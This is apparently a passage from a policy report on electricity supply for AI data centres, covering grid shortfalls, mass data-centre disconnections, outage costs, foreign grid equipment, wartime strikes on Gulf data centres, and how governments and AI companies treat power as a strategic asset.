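PJM's auctions suggest that it will reach a high risk of shortages before 2029, the year NERC had expected. In each auction, PJM buys promises of dependable capacity for a future year. For the year starting in June 2028, it obtained 149,182 megawatts, which was 6,831 megawatts, or 4.4 per cent, less than it needs to limit shortages to one event in ten years (PJM, 2026). The auction for the year before also fell about 6,500 megawatts short.

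PJM still has a reserve margin of 14.7 per cent above forecast peak demand, and it planned a special purchase of extra capacity, so the shortfall does not mean that it expects blackouts. But the price had already reached the regulators' cap, and the auction brought in only 525 megawatts from new plants and upgrades, while the forecast peak rose by about 2,000 megawatts.

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Resource Adequacy Report* (2025) warned that outages could become a hundred times as common by 2030. The department simulated the grid hour by hour under the weather of past years and counted the hours in which some demand would go unmet. The average rose from 8.1 hours a year to 817.7 in the worst case, according to the trade publication Utility Dive. It still rose 34-fold with no plant closures.

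An hour counts in full even if only a few customers lose power, so 817 hours does not mean that a typical household would be without power for 34 days. The department's standard, for example, allows 2.4 hours of lost load a year, but only 0.002 per cent of the year's electricity may go undelivered, which is about ten and a half minutes of average use.

The forecast also depends on pessimistic assumptions about power plants. GridLab (2025), an energy research group, pointed out that the department assumed 104 GW of closures by 2030, twice the total in federal records of owners' plans, and no new plants after 2026. NERC later counted about the same capacity closing, but over ten years. The department has since used emergency powers more than 40 times to keep old plants running, so it is itself preventing the closures that its worst case assumes. NERC's *Statement on DOE Resource Adequacy Report*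 (2025) agreed with the department's general conclusion but noted important differences in data and assumptions. The forecast of an increase is credible, but a hundredfold increase is unlikely.

Even that outcome would do limited harm to data centres that were already running. If every American data centre had no backup and shut down for all 817 hours, the country would lose about 9 per cent of its computing and, with compute doubling every ten months, would be 1.4 months behind. In practice, most sites have generators. Texas lets ERCOT cut off new large consumers in an emergency, and other grid operators can ask the Department of Energy to let them order data centres onto their own generators as a last resort. A lack of generation sets AI back much more when it leads a utility to refuse or postpone a new connection.

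### Data centres that leave the grid all at once

Data centres can also cause trouble for the grid. When a line fails, automatic switches isolate it within a fraction of a second, and most customers notice a flicker at worst. But a data centre's equipment detects the dip in voltage and switches the site to an uninterruptible power supply, a bank of batteries that powers it until generators start. The computers keep running, but demand on the grid suddenly drops by a very large amount.

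In July 2024, 60 data centres in Northern Virginia dropped off the grid together, taking about 1,500 megawatts of demand with them, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts when 60 data centers dropped off*. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* reports that the event began with a fault on a 230-kilovolt line, which the grid's protection handled as intended. Equipment on the line tried repeatedly to restore it, causing six voltage dips in 82 seconds. Many data centres are set to switch to backup power after the third such dip within a minute, a design that Bauer (2025) calls "3 strikes you're out" in *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts*.

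A sudden loss of demand is dangerous because power plants briefly produce more power than customers use. The generators speed up, which raises the grid's frequency, and voltage rises because less power is flowing through the lines. If either rises too far, power plants and other equipment disconnect to avoid damage, and the disturbance spreads. NS Energy's *NERC on data centres and grid voltage disturbances* explains that engineers have long planned for the sudden loss of a large power plant, but not for the loss of so much demand. In 2024 the frequency stayed within safe limits, and operators brought the voltage down.

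The losses have grown since then. In July 2026 a mechanical failure took another 230-kilovolt line out of service in Northern Virginia. Demand first fell by 2,970 megawatts, PJM reported, and the rise in voltage that followed caused more data centres to disconnect. Operators restored the balance between supply and demand within nine minutes, compared with the 30 that NERC's standard allows, according to Utility Dive. Utility Dive also lists similar events in Ireland, which has a smaller grid.

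| Date | Place | Demand lost, MW |
|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | Ireland | 74 |
| December 2022 | Ireland | 204 |
| July 2024 | Northern Virginia | about 1,500 |
| January 2025 | Ireland | 321 |
| May 2025 | Ireland | 387 |
| 2025 | Northern Virginia | about 1,500 |
| July 2026 | Northern Virginia | 2,970 in the first drop |

None of these events caused a blackout, but the amount of demand a grid could suddenly lose grows with the number of data centres in one place. Virginia had about 11,300 megawatts of data centres in operation and another 37,500 planned, according to a count that Song and colleagues reproduce. The first drop in July 2026 equalled about a quarter of the operating total. If companies built everything they have planned and a quarter of the combined total disconnected at once, the grid would lose about 12,000 megawatts of demand in seconds.

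A fairly simple remedy is for grid operators to require data centres to stay connected through a brief voltage dip, or to return quickly after one. The Irish operators have proposed that a data centre restore at least 90 per cent of its demand within half a second of the voltage recovering. Song and colleagues compared the rules of nine operators and found that those in Texas, Alberta, Denmark, the Netherlands and France already have such a requirement, though PJM does not.

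Large training jobs cause a different problem because their chips all pause and restart together, which makes a site's demand rise and fall in a regular rhythm. Meta reported swings of tens of megawatts when it trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 GPUs in 2024, and the largest clusters are now many times bigger. If the rhythm matches a natural frequency of the grid or a generator, each swing can add to the last. Dozens of scientists from Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI have warned that such swings can physically damage grid equipment, according to E&E News' *AI boom sparks rare warning of ‘significant risks’ to grid*. Operators can smooth the demand with batteries or by giving idle chips dummy work, though dummy work wastes some electricity.

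On 4 May 2026 NERC issued a Level 3 alert, its most serious kind, because demand was dropping and oscillating too fast for operators to respond, as NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) explains. The text of the alert, NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), sets out seven "essential actions" for grid companies:

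- Collect detailed technical data from each data centre, and model its computers separately from its cooling.
- Study how much computing load an area can take before it becomes unstable, and what would happen if much of it left at once.
- Repeat the safety studies when a data centre grows, changes its settings or switches to a different use, such as from cryptocurrency to AI training.
- Test each site before it enters service, if possible at full load and with the voltage 10 per cent above and below normal.
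- Make sure that an ordinary fault does not cut off computing load, and work with customers so that their equipment can ride through one.
- Install devices that record what each site does during a disturbance.
- Set up direct communication between grid control rooms and data centres.

Grid companies had to acknowledge the alert by 11 May and report by 3 August on what they were doing, but NERC cannot punish them for failing to take the seven actions. NERC did not send the alert to data centre owners, who control the equipment that causes the drops. It is working to bring data centres of 20 megawatts or more under its authority and to write binding standards, which FERC would have to approve. In the meantime, grid companies have the strongest reason to act, since a regional blackout would also cut off their other customers.

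### What an outage costs

After an outage, a training run resumes from its latest saved copy, or checkpoint, and repeats only the work done since. Saving takes time, so operators must balance the cost of frequent saves against the cost of repeated work. A standard approximation for the best interval is

interval = √(2 × time to save × average time between failures)

If a save takes one minute and something fails every three hours, the best interval between saves is about 19 minutes, and each failure loses nine or ten minutes of work on average.

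Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3, or about one every three hours. Faulty chips and other hardware caused most of them. The cluster still spent more than 90 per cent of its time on useful work. Developers have to prepare for frequent failures anyway, and the same preparation protects them when the power goes out.

At a market rent of $2.40 per GPU-hour, a two-hour blackout would cost a training run on 100,000 H100 GPUs about $760,000 in computing time, including ten minutes of repeated work and an hour to restart. That is only 0.13 per cent of the computing cost of a 100-day run. The loss would be much higher if the power failed abruptly enough to damage equipment, or if the checkpoints were stored only at the site and were lost.

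Users need answers from inference at once, so a company can protect the service from an outage only by sending requests to other sites with spare capacity. Suppose a company has ten equal sites, each running at 70 per cent of capacity. If one fails, the other nine can take over its work by running at 78 per cent. If all ten were at 95 per cent, the other nine would need to run at 106 per cent, and some customers would get slow answers or none. A shortage of compute therefore makes outages worse, because it leaves less spare capacity to cover them.

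The direct loss from outages is still small compared with the loss from opening late. In the Carnegie model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, a new 100-megawatt data centre earns about $6.5 million a day, so it would have to stand idle for more than 80 days to lose as much as it would by opening a year late. But lost revenue is a poor measure of the harm when the customer is a hospital or an army. For a government that relies on AI, an hour without inference during a crisis could matter more than a week's delay to the next model.

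### Equipment from abroad

A country that imports its grid equipment depends on foreign suppliers to expand and repair its grid. Waiting times for large transformers and power cables roughly doubled between 2021 and 2024, according to International Energy Agency figures that Song and colleagues cite. In NERC's latest count, at least 390 of nearly 900 North American transmission projects were behind schedule, and supply problems were one of several causes.

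The same shortage makes damage harder to repair. In December 2022 attackers damaged two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, and about 45,000 customers lost power, some of them for days. Utilities keep some spare transformers, but the largest are often built to order. If an attack or a storm destroyed more transformers than utilities had spares to replace, a data centre might wait as long for a new one as it did for its first.

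China is both a supplier and the main rival. American utilities buy most of their imported large transformers from other countries, such as South Korea and Mexico, but they depend on China far more for batteries, since Chinese companies make most of the world's lithium-ion cells. In the federal records that GridLab cites, planned additions by 2030 include 53 GW of batteries and 35 GW of gas plants. A Chinese embargo on batteries would therefore threaten more of the planned American capacity than an embargo on transformers.

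China has shown it is willing to use this kind of pressure. In October 2025 it announced export controls on some lithium-ion batteries and the materials for them, then suspended the controls a month later as part of a trade truce. An embargo would slow new construction but would not shut down equipment that is already running, and American buyers would have some time to find other suppliers, at a higher price.

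The fear that China could switch off equipment remotely is harder to assess. Three often-cited episodes support different conclusions.

In 2019 the American government diverted a Chinese-made transformer from the port of Houston to a national laboratory for inspection. It has never published evidence of tampering, so the episode shows only that officials were worried. Any hidden control would have to be in the attached electronics, such as monitors and voltage regulators, because a transformer itself is mostly steel, copper and oil.

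In May 2025 Reuters reported that American experts had found undocumented communication devices, including cellular radios, in some Chinese-made inverters and batteries. Inverters connect solar panels and batteries to the grid. Such a device could let someone bypass a utility's firewall, but it could also be an ordinary part that the maker failed to list. Reuters' sources did not say how many products the experts had examined, and nobody has shown that the devices were there for sabotage.

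The best evidence that remote shutdown is possible is a November 2024 incident in which somebody in China disabled inverters in the United States and elsewhere during a dispute between a manufacturer and its distributor. Many manufacturers can reach their products over the internet to update the software, so remote shutdown doesn't require secret hardware. There is no public evidence that the Chinese government has ordered such a shutdown in another country.

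If someone did switch off several gigawatts of inverters together, the grid would suddenly lose supply, rather than demand as in the Virginia events. Grids are better prepared for a loss of supply, but only up to a certain size. A data centre would switch to backup and probably carry on for a day or more. Utilities can reduce the danger cheaply by cutting off remote access that they do not control, without replacing the Chinese hardware.

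### The 2026 war in the Gulf

The war with Iran included the first clear case of an enemy striking large commercial data centres. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran at the end of February 2026, Iran launched missiles and drones at targets around the Gulf. Amazon said that drones directly hit two of its data centres in the UAE and that a drone that landed nearby damaged a site in Bahrain. The strikes damaged the buildings and their power supply, and water used to put out fires caused more damage.

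Amazon divides its cloud in the UAE into three zones so that customers can keep working if one fails. The strikes disabled two. Companies that had spread their data across zones within the country still lost service, and Amazon advised customers to move their work to other regions. These sites provided general cloud computing rather than training for the most advanced models, so the outages affected banks, delivery apps and other everyday users.

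It is less certain that Iran chose the data centres because of the work they did. Fars, an Iranian news agency, said the site in Bahrain was targeted because it supported the American military. That may be the real reason or a justification given afterwards. In April, though, Iran's Revolutionary Guards explicitly threatened to destroy Stargate UAE if the United States attacked Iranian power plants.

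The threat did not stop the project, although Reuters' sources said the UAE had revised its plans after the attacks. The threat may have a larger effect on the next investor's decision. Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that an 18-month delay caused by the war would drop the UAE from first place to fourth in their ranking. Judging by how much the same delay would lower the value of an American site, a data centre in the UAE would go from being worth 3.5 per cent more than one in the United States to about 5 per cent less.

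Insurance could cancel the UAE's advantage even without any delay. Property policies usually exclude war, so owners must buy separate cover or carry the risk themselves. At Stargate UAE's reported price of $30 billion for a gigawatt, a 100-megawatt site costs about $3 billion. War cover at an illustrative 1 per cent of that would cost $30 million a year. Over the model's twelve years, the premiums and the lower final value of the business would together remove roughly $350 million, the UAE's entire lead.

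The war also disrupted the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil and liquefied natural gas used to pass. Higher fuel prices alone would hardly affect American AI. In the Carnegie model, a 100-megawatt American site that starts out powered by its own turbines would lose about $20 million of its $10 billion value if the price of natural gas doubled.

A long closure could do more damage by reducing the supply of chips. Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced AI processors and generates more than 40 per cent of its electricity from imported gas. Before the war about a third of that gas came from Qatar, and Taiwan stores only enough for a couple of weeks. If Taiwan could not replace the lost cargoes and had to ration power to its factories, American companies would soon be short of chips as well as electricity. China would suffer less directly, because export controls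 already keep most of those chips out and coal supplies much of its power. A power shortage in Taiwan might therefore weaken America's position in AI more than a shortage in Virginia would.

### Concentrated sites as targets

A data centre is a tempting target because it holds so much value in one place, is large and easy to find on satellite pictures, and is full of equipment that takes months to replace. The law of armed conflict protects civilian property, but a building can lose that protection if it makes an effective contribution to an enemy's military action. Armies increasingly use commercial clouds, so an attacker will often be able to argue that a data centre has lost its protection, whether or not the argument is sound. Power plants and substations are more familiar targets, and Russia has attacked Ukraine's repeatedly since 2022.

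The effect of losing one site depends on how many a country has. Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana, the world's largest, needs about 1.45 GW if cooling and losses add 40 per cent. That is less than 7 per cent of what all the AI chips in the United States need. Losing the campus would set the country's total compute back by about a month if that compute doubles every ten months. Anthropic, which uses the campus, would be set back by far more than a month.

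Few other countries could absorb such a loss. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, all the major AI data centres that European companies and governments have publicly reported appear to contain less computing power than New Carlisle. A country with a single national cluster, perhaps built to provide reliable computing in a crisis, would lose nearly all its domestic capacity in one successful attack.

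Spreading computers among several places reduces this risk. Every site in Epoch AI's 23-site training run would hold a complete copy of the model, so if an attack destroyed one site, the others could finish the run with about 4 per cent fewer chips and lose almost no progress. Amazon's experience in the UAE suggests that the sites should be far apart, and preferably not all within range of the same enemy. However, each extra copy gives thieves another place to steal the model from, so a government worried mainly about espionage would prefer a few heavily guarded sites to the larger number that one worried mainly about missiles would want.

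Backup power can carry a data centre through most accidents on the grid, but not through a campaign that keeps destroying substations faster than crews can repair them. Batteries cover the first minutes and diesel generators the next day or two, after which the site needs fuel deliveries. A data centre with its own gas plant does not depend on the grid, but it depends on one pipeline and one set of turbines, usually next to the computers. More than half of the capacity planned for Stargate's American sites will rely on such plants. They are a quick way to get power in peacetime, but adding a grid connection would make the sites safer in a war.

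## How governments count electricity in AI leadership, and whether it is a security asset

Governments now include electricity in their AI plans, but they measure it in different ways. Most of these measures poorly predict whether a data centre will have power when its chips arrive.

### What the official plans measure

In July 2025 the Trump administration published *America's AI Action Plan*, its strategy for winning what it calls a race for global dominance in AI. The plan justifies new power plants with one comparison, claiming that American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has rapidly built out its grid. The claim about American capacity is wrong as stated, because the country's generating capacity has roughly doubled since the end of the 1970s. Growth in electricity output did stall later, mainly because demand stopped growing.

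The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), reproduced in full by AGORA, directs federal agencies to keep existing power plants open, get more out of existing power lines, and quickly connect "dispatchable" plants, whose output operators can raise when needed. Its section on the grid sets no gigawatt target, deadline or maximum wait for a connection. The plan also directs the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to regularly compare how far American and rival security services have adopted AI, but it does not require a similar comparison of how quickly each country can power a data centre.

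An executive order Trump signed the same day does set numerical thresholds, but for deciding which projects can get federal support. Under *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), a project qualifies if it adds more than 100 megawatts of demand, if its sponsor commits at least $500 million, or if it protects national security. Qualifying projects may receive loans, grants, tax incentives, federal land and faster environmental reviews. The order lists equipment for gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal power, and any other "dispatchable baseload" source. It does not name wind or solar, although Newkirk and colleagues found that off-grid solar could power a training site sooner than off-grid gas. Batteries might qualify as backup power.

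China's planners set more detailed targets. Their power plan for 2026 to 2030 includes a binding index of supply adequacy, an expected total capacity and a goal for how much wind and solar output the grid should use. The programme to move computing west, which Pochelyntsev traces to a plan of May 2021, adds measures of signal delay and cooling efficiency. According to official figures that Kalra and colleagues cite, the best new Chinese data centres have achieved a PUE of 1.04, compared with an average of 1.10 across Google's whole fleet. None of these measures shows whether the chips are in use, and if ChinaTalk's estimate of about 20 per cent is roughly right, idle chips are the largest source of waste.

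Britain comes closest to measuring the right quantity. Its Compute Roadmap of July 2025 estimates that the country will need at least 6 GW of data centre capacity suitable for AI by 2030. At full load, that capacity would use about 18 per cent of the electricity Britain generates. The estimate does not cover the price of British electricity or who will equip the data centres with chips.

The European Commission's April 2025 AI Continent Action Plan aims to at least triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years, but it measures the planned AI Gigafactories by their number of chips. European law also requires larger data centres to report their energy and water use. Those reports help climate policy, but power usage effectiveness (PUE), a measure of a data centre's energy efficiency, doesn't reflect how long the centre waited for its grid connection.

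### What market data miss

Most American states require utilities to publish plans, usually covering 20 years, for meeting demand at the lowest cost. Analysts combine these plans with prices and past completion rates to forecast supply. Kalra and colleagues warn that in the Gulf, such data underestimate what a determined government will build, and this warning also applies to China.

Their best evidence comes from China. In 2002 China launched a 50-year project to move 44.8 billion cubic metres of water a year from south to north, at an estimated cost of $62 billion. The government went ahead without evidence that northern cities would pay the full cost. It built its west-to-east power lines in the same way, planning three corridors of more than 40 GW each by 2020. A forecaster who looked only at the western provinces' weak demand for electricity would have expected few power stations there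 and even fewer lines.

Neom, the Saudi example Kalra and colleagues use, helps their argument much less. The project includes a city 170 kilometres long with no conventional roads or cars, on a desert site with few people. By their own account, private investment has lagged and planners have cut back several parts of the project. The state kept spending anyway, so market data would have misled anyone predicting how much Saudi Arabia would spend. But investors' reluctance was a good guide to how much of the city would be built.

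The Chinese government controls the steel, land and state-owned companies needed to build a transmission line. A new city needs residents and outside investors, who can refuse. For AI, a government can order power stations, substations and buildings, but it cannot force Nvidia to sell it chips or foreign customers to use its models. RAND's argument is therefore convincing about electricity but much weaker about the AI that the electricity is meant to support.

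The choice of examples also favours the argument. Kalra and colleagues picked projects that were well documented in English and visibly tied to national strategy, and they acknowledge that other projects might look different. A project that a ministry quietly abandoned is unlikely to appear.

Official figures can be too high, and not only in the Gulf. Chinese local governments and state companies may overstate their progress towards a five-year plan. If market data tend to be too low and official data too high, an analyst needs physical evidence, such as electricity generated or cooling equipment visible from space. Such evidence strongly supports China's lead in electricity, but gives less support to claims about its computing programme.

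### What AI companies told Washington

Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (July 2025) forecast that American AI would need at least 50 GW of electric capacity by 2028. One of the two methods used to reach this figure drew on other forecasts, including RAND's figure of 117 GW worldwide by 2028. The United States accounts for almost half of the world's data centre power use, so its share would be a little under 60 GW. The research firm SemiAnalysis, also cited, estimated 56 GW for American AI computing equipment alone.

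Anthropic also estimated demand from the size of single training runs. It expected to use a 2 GW data centre for one run in 2027 and a 5 GW one in 2028. If four or five companies did the same, training would need 20 to 25 GW in 2028, and many experts expect inference to need at least as much. The two methods give similar results, but they only weakly confirm each other because both assume that developers will keep adding chips at roughly the recent rate.

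OpenAI's *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025) compared whole countries and described an "electron gap", with China adding 429 GW of generating capacity in 2024, equal to a third of total US capacity. A month later, Lehane (2025), the company's chief global affairs officer, asked the White House science office to set a national target of 100 GW of new capacity a year. He put US additions in 2024 at 51 GW.

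| Forecast or goal | Made in | Latest comparable figure |
|---|---|---|
| American AI needs 50 GW by 2028 (Anthropic) | July 2025 | Chips needing nearly 22 GW by the end of 2025 |
| One training run uses 2 GW in 2027 and 5 GW in 2028 (Anthropic) | July 2025 | Largest single site about 1.45 GW in November 2026 |
| 100 GW of new American generating capacity a year (OpenAI) | October 2025 | Over 58 GW added in the year before summer 2026, on the grids NERC oversees |
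| 10 GW of Stargate data centres (OpenAI) | January 2025 | About 1.2 GW running in the United States, all at Abilene |

Anthropic's national forecast has held up well so far. Pochelyntsev reports that the power used by AI data centres worldwide rose by 50 per cent in 2025. If American demand grew at that rate from 22 GW, it would reach 50 GW around the end of 2027, a year earlier than forecast, though slow construction would delay this. If only the 5 GW that Sightline Climate found under construction for 2026 opens on time, the country would need to add between 11 and 12 GW in both 2027 and 2028 to meet the forecast.

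The forecast for a single training run is bolder, because EPRI expected the largest run to need only 1 to 2 GW in 2028. But if the largest site keeps doubling its power every ten months, it will pass 5 GW around May 2028, and its owner could use all that power for one run.

OpenAI's target is harder to judge because how much demand a gigawatt of capacity can meet depends on the power source. By Epoch AI's one-in-five rule, 100 GW of solar panels would support about 20 GW of data centres, whereas PJM would count 100 GW of gas plants as 78 GW at peak demand. Gas alone could not meet the target, since GE Vernova plans to make only 30 GW of turbines a year by 2030 for customers worldwide. The United States could add 100 GW a year only with a lot of solar power and storage, which the July 2025 order does little to encourage.

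Even for recent years, figures for American capacity additions depend on the method of counting, and an official could choose one to show that the grid was stagnant or booming. Kalra and colleagues put additions at about 1 GW a year since 2010, while the CSIS total of 172 GW averages about 12 GW a year. OpenAI's figure of 51 GW for 2024 appears to include every new plant without subtracting closures.

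Both companies followed their forecasts with requests for faster permits. Anthropic proposed letting developers build on military and Energy Department land, where they could avoid state and local zoning. It also described how the federal government could require a utility to connect a project that national security depended on. Lehane asked for quicker permits under the clean air and water laws, tax credits for data centres, and shorter environmental reviews where AI affected national security.

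The companies' interest matters more for judging their remedies than their forecasts, which could still be right, and Anthropic's may prove too low. A developer gains most of the benefit from a faster permit, while its neighbours live with the turbines. The schedule in Anthropic's paper also limits what reform can do. Construction takes up to two years, so a large site needs its approvals by the end of 2026 to open by 2028. PJM's new process will open nearly a year too late to meet that deadline.

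### Expanding the supply

Lehane calls electricity "a strategic asset". A government could take that as a reason to expand the supply, protect it, or withhold it from others, and the evidence differs for each.

The main argument for expansion is that a government short of power during a crisis cannot build a transmission line or a transformer factory before the crisis ends. Private companies may also build less than the country needs. GE Vernova has sold turbines years in advance, yet its chief executive sees no need to invest more to meet current demand. That is sensible for a manufacturer that would be left with an idle factory if the AI boom ended. A government can take on some of that risk by promising to buy the equipment.

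On 20 April 2026 Trump issued five determinations under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for directing industry towards national defence. They cover coal, oil, gas, grid equipment and large energy projects generally. According to Mondaq's *New Defense Production Act Presidential Determinations Authorize Department Of Energy Action*, the Energy Department can now offer loans, guarantees and purchase commitments without first meeting the law's usual conditions, such as notifying Congress and waiting. The memorandum on grid equipment, *Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 303 of the Defense Production Act* (Federal Register, 2026), cites Trump's January 2025 finding that inadequate energy infrastructure was an "unusual and extraordinary threat". Trump had already given the department authority to direct contracts for energy needs in March 2026, according to the Federation of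 American Scientists' *Trump's DPA Play*.

However, a lack of money may not be the obstacle. Mondaq's *President Trump Invokes DPA Title III For Fossil Fuel And Grid Expansion* expresses doubt that federal finance can do much for projects that are also waiting for sites, permits, parts and builders. Under its interpretation, the determinations do not waive the permits. AI companies already have a strong reason to pay for power themselves, so a subsidy might only fund what they would have done anyway.

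This objection is persuasive for power plants that serve a single data centre. It is weaker for transformers, because no single buyer will finance a factory that supplies the whole country. If the government ordered a few hundred transformers of standard designs and AI demand then fell short of expectations, utilities could use them to replace old ones. A gas plant beside an empty data centre would be harder to reuse.

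### Protecting it

In May 2025 Trump issued *Deploying Advanced Nuclear Reactor Technologies for National Security* (Federal Register, 2025), an order telling the Energy Department to begin designating some AI data centres as critical defence facilities. It covers data centres that are located at the department's facilities or work with them, and gives their power supply protected status. Its rationale is that computing for national security needs power that neither an enemy nor a grid failure can interrupt. The order directs the Army to have a reactor running at a domestic base by the end of September 2028, and sets the Energy Department a goal of operating one at its own first site by November 2027. Iran's strikes on data centres in the Gulf have since made the danger more credible.

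The danger is also the main military argument for domestic computing. The AI Action Plan recommends that the Pentagon sign agreements with cloud companies giving it priority access to computing in a national emergency. Such agreements are most useful at home, where American courts can enforce them, soldiers can guard the buildings and no foreign government can object to the work. The plan also calls for data centres that could resist attacks by the most capable states, and that level of security would be harder to guarantee abroad.

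In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, a paper for the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, Graylin argues that the armed forces' own procedures hold them back. Approving a model for secret work can take more than a year. He cites reports that American planners prepared the 2026 operations against Iran with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that was then 20 months old. A military using models that old would gain more from faster approval than from another gigawatt of electricity.

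Military demand could still rise sharply in a long war, as analysts and commanders gave more work to AI. The United States could meet such a surge by taking over commercial computing capacity, since it has far more than any other country. The military case therefore supports hardening a modest number of American sites and agreeing in advance who gets priority, but not treating every commercial campus as a defence facility. It is a stronger argument for building more capacity in countries like Britain or Germany, which have much less computing at home to take over.

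American policy has not settled whether data centres should be the first or the last customers to lose grid power. Combs (2026), in *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*, reported in October that an emergency order had authorised a power distributor to move large customers on to their backup supplies. That is reasonable for a site that has generators and does ordinary commercial work. But a data centre that the Pentagon relies on may look much the same to a grid operator, who will need to identify such sites before an emergency.

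Protecting the grid can also hinder its expansion. In August 2026 Trump signed an order allowing the Energy Department to block or restrict foreign-made grid equipment that is linked to certain foreign entities and poses a security risk. National Law Review's *White House Issues Bulk-Power System Executive Order* (2026) reports that the administration justified the order partly by citing the needs of AI and data centres. The order also covers software and remote access, and the department may set conditions on equipment already in use.

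The inverter shutdown of 2024 makes the danger plausible. But a ban broad enough to cover Chinese batteries could delay more power than sabotage has cut off so far. Rules against remote access would delay fewer projects. In early October, the department was still asking for comments on the order's scope.

### Withholding it

OpenAI's *Seizing the AI opportunity* (2025) says that "electrons are the new oil". The comparison brings to mind the embargo of 1973, when Arab producers stopped selling oil to the United States and the world price roughly quadrupled within months. As with oil, most of the economy needs electricity, and new supply takes years to build.

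Countries can ship oil across an ocean and store it for years, but they can't do either with large amounts of electricity. A government can cut off power only to neighbours connected to its grid. Lehane cites America's Strategic Petroleum Reserve as a precedent, but the reserve he proposes would hold copper, aluminium, rare earths and raw materials for chips rather than electricity. Anthropic suggests a reserve of turbines and grid components, which would probably be more useful because a spare transformer could save a damaged site years of waiting.

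Price also matters less. If the price of electricity quadrupled, as oil's did, electricity costs in the Carnegie model would rise from under 3 per cent of a new data centre's revenue to at most 12 per cent, and the owner would still keep the chips running.

A country with plentiful power can, however, turn it into computing and decide who may use it. The United States already controls who may use the computing that American chips provide, most recently through its November 2026 rule on renting them to Chinese companies abroad. The Action Plan calls for American firms to export complete packages of chips, models and software to allies so that they do not turn to China. Those allies could then lose access to American technology in a dispute with Washington.

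Graylin objects that withholding technology speeds up the search for alternatives. He estimates that Chinese models went from 12–14 months behind to two or three while the United States was tightening its export controls. Hassabis estimates a lag of six months, which would still be much shorter than before. But Chinese companies have done far worse at replacing foreign chips than at catching up in models, so withholding chips can be somewhat effective for some years.

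The power to deny computing to other countries comes from chips, though. China can deny very little despite having more electricity than any other country, while the United States can deny a great deal despite its slow grid. Of the three policies, this one gives the least reason to call electricity a strategic asset.

### Whether there is a race to win

Graylin's larger complaint is that American policy assumes the first country to build AI as capable as people across most tasks would gain a lasting, perhaps permanent, advantage. He argues that AI improves continuously, that rivals soon copy each advance, and that even the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. If he is right, a few months' delay in opening data centres would inconvenience companies but have little effect on the balance of power.

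The disagreement is about whether a lead grows by itself. People who believe in a decisive lead expect AI to take over much of AI research, so that the leading country improves faster and extends its lead. A few months' advantage could then matter a lot, and the compute to run millions of automated researchers would matter more than it does now. Graylin's evidence that the gap has narrowed comes from a period when people still did most of the research, so it cannot rule out a lead that grows once AI does more of it.

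He also compares the two countries to hunters who can catch a stag only by cooperating but can each catch hares alone. He says America is chasing the stag, superintelligence, by itself while China collects hares by putting ordinary AI to work. The analogy assumes that neither country can reach superintelligence alone, which Americans who want to win the race dispute.

The view that adoption matters more than having the largest models is better supported. Graylin reports that recent Chinese models come within a few per cent of leading American ones at about a tenth of the price, and that ByteDance's chatbot has passed 100 million daily users. In April 2026 four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, were Chinese. OpenRouter's customers can switch to a cheaper model unusually easily, so its rankings probably overstate China's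 share of the wider market. But in the Action Plan the administration also names slow adoption, especially in large organisations, as the bottleneck to AI's full potential, and singles out health care. Kalra and colleagues similarly conclude that the value of AI lies in using it.

Electricity still matters on this view. A hospital that adopts AI needs inference every day, and running it for hospitals across a country takes a lot of power. Graylin himself lists China's new power capacity among the foundations of its AI deployment. If adoption decides the contest, a country needs affordable power for many ordinary data centres over many years, and has less reason to rush to supply 5 GW to one campus. That would favour general grid repairs over special treatment for the largest AI projects.

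Amory Lovins, the American energy analyst who co-founded RMI, doubts the demand forecasts. He recalls that in 1999 the coal industry promoted a claim that information technology would soon need half of America's electricity. By 2014 data centres used less than 2 per cent, because computers had become more efficient and the original calculation had greatly exaggerated the internet's electricity use at the time. Lovins warns that investors and utilities could repeat the mistake.

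Analysts measure data centres' electricity use much better now than they did in 1999, and some recent forecasts have been too low. Anthropic cites a 2023 forecast that AI data centres worldwide would need 14 to 19 GW by 2028, but the chips sold by the end of 2025 already needed about 30 GW. Lovins's warning applies best to forecasts based on connection requests, such as those in the Texas queue.

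### What the label costs

Once officials call something a security asset, they find it easier to set aside ordinary objections about price, pollution and local consent. Pochelyntsev notes that those objections became an issue in the 2026 American midterm elections. Several states have considered or imposed pauses on new data centres.

The administration's response to concern about household electricity bills is the Ratepayer Protection Pledge of March 2026. In the White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* (2026), David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI, says that seven companies, including Amazon, Google and OpenAI, agreed to pay for all the new generation their data centres require. Inside Climate News points out that the promises are not binding, and reports Trump's remark that the data centres "need some P.R. help". The American Nuclear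 Society's *The Ratepayer Protection Pledge* later reported that 281 organisations and 23 states had joined. The White House says the pledge now covers 80 per cent of the power delivered to American homes and businesses.

That percentage measures how many utilities and states have signed, not whether anyone's bill is lower. Paying for a new plant also doesn't hold down prices before the plant opens. A data centre that connects to PJM's grid in 2027 competes with households for the capacity that exists in 2027, even if its owner has paid for a gas plant due in 2030. State regulators could do more than the pledge by writing the companies' promises into the rates they approve.

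The court hearing the case over xAI's Mississippi turbines has so far limited the use of national security to excuse pollution. If the Justice Department's national security argument had succeeded, any developer with a government contract might have tried it. The people breathing the exhaust would have had no way to test whether the defence work needed all of those turbines or only a fraction of them.

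The label has also become a new argument for keeping old coal plants open. Besides ordering plants to stay open, the Energy Department can now use the Defense Production Act to finance coal supply and extend the plants' lives. Industry groups welcomed that support, and environmental groups called it an abuse of emergency powers.

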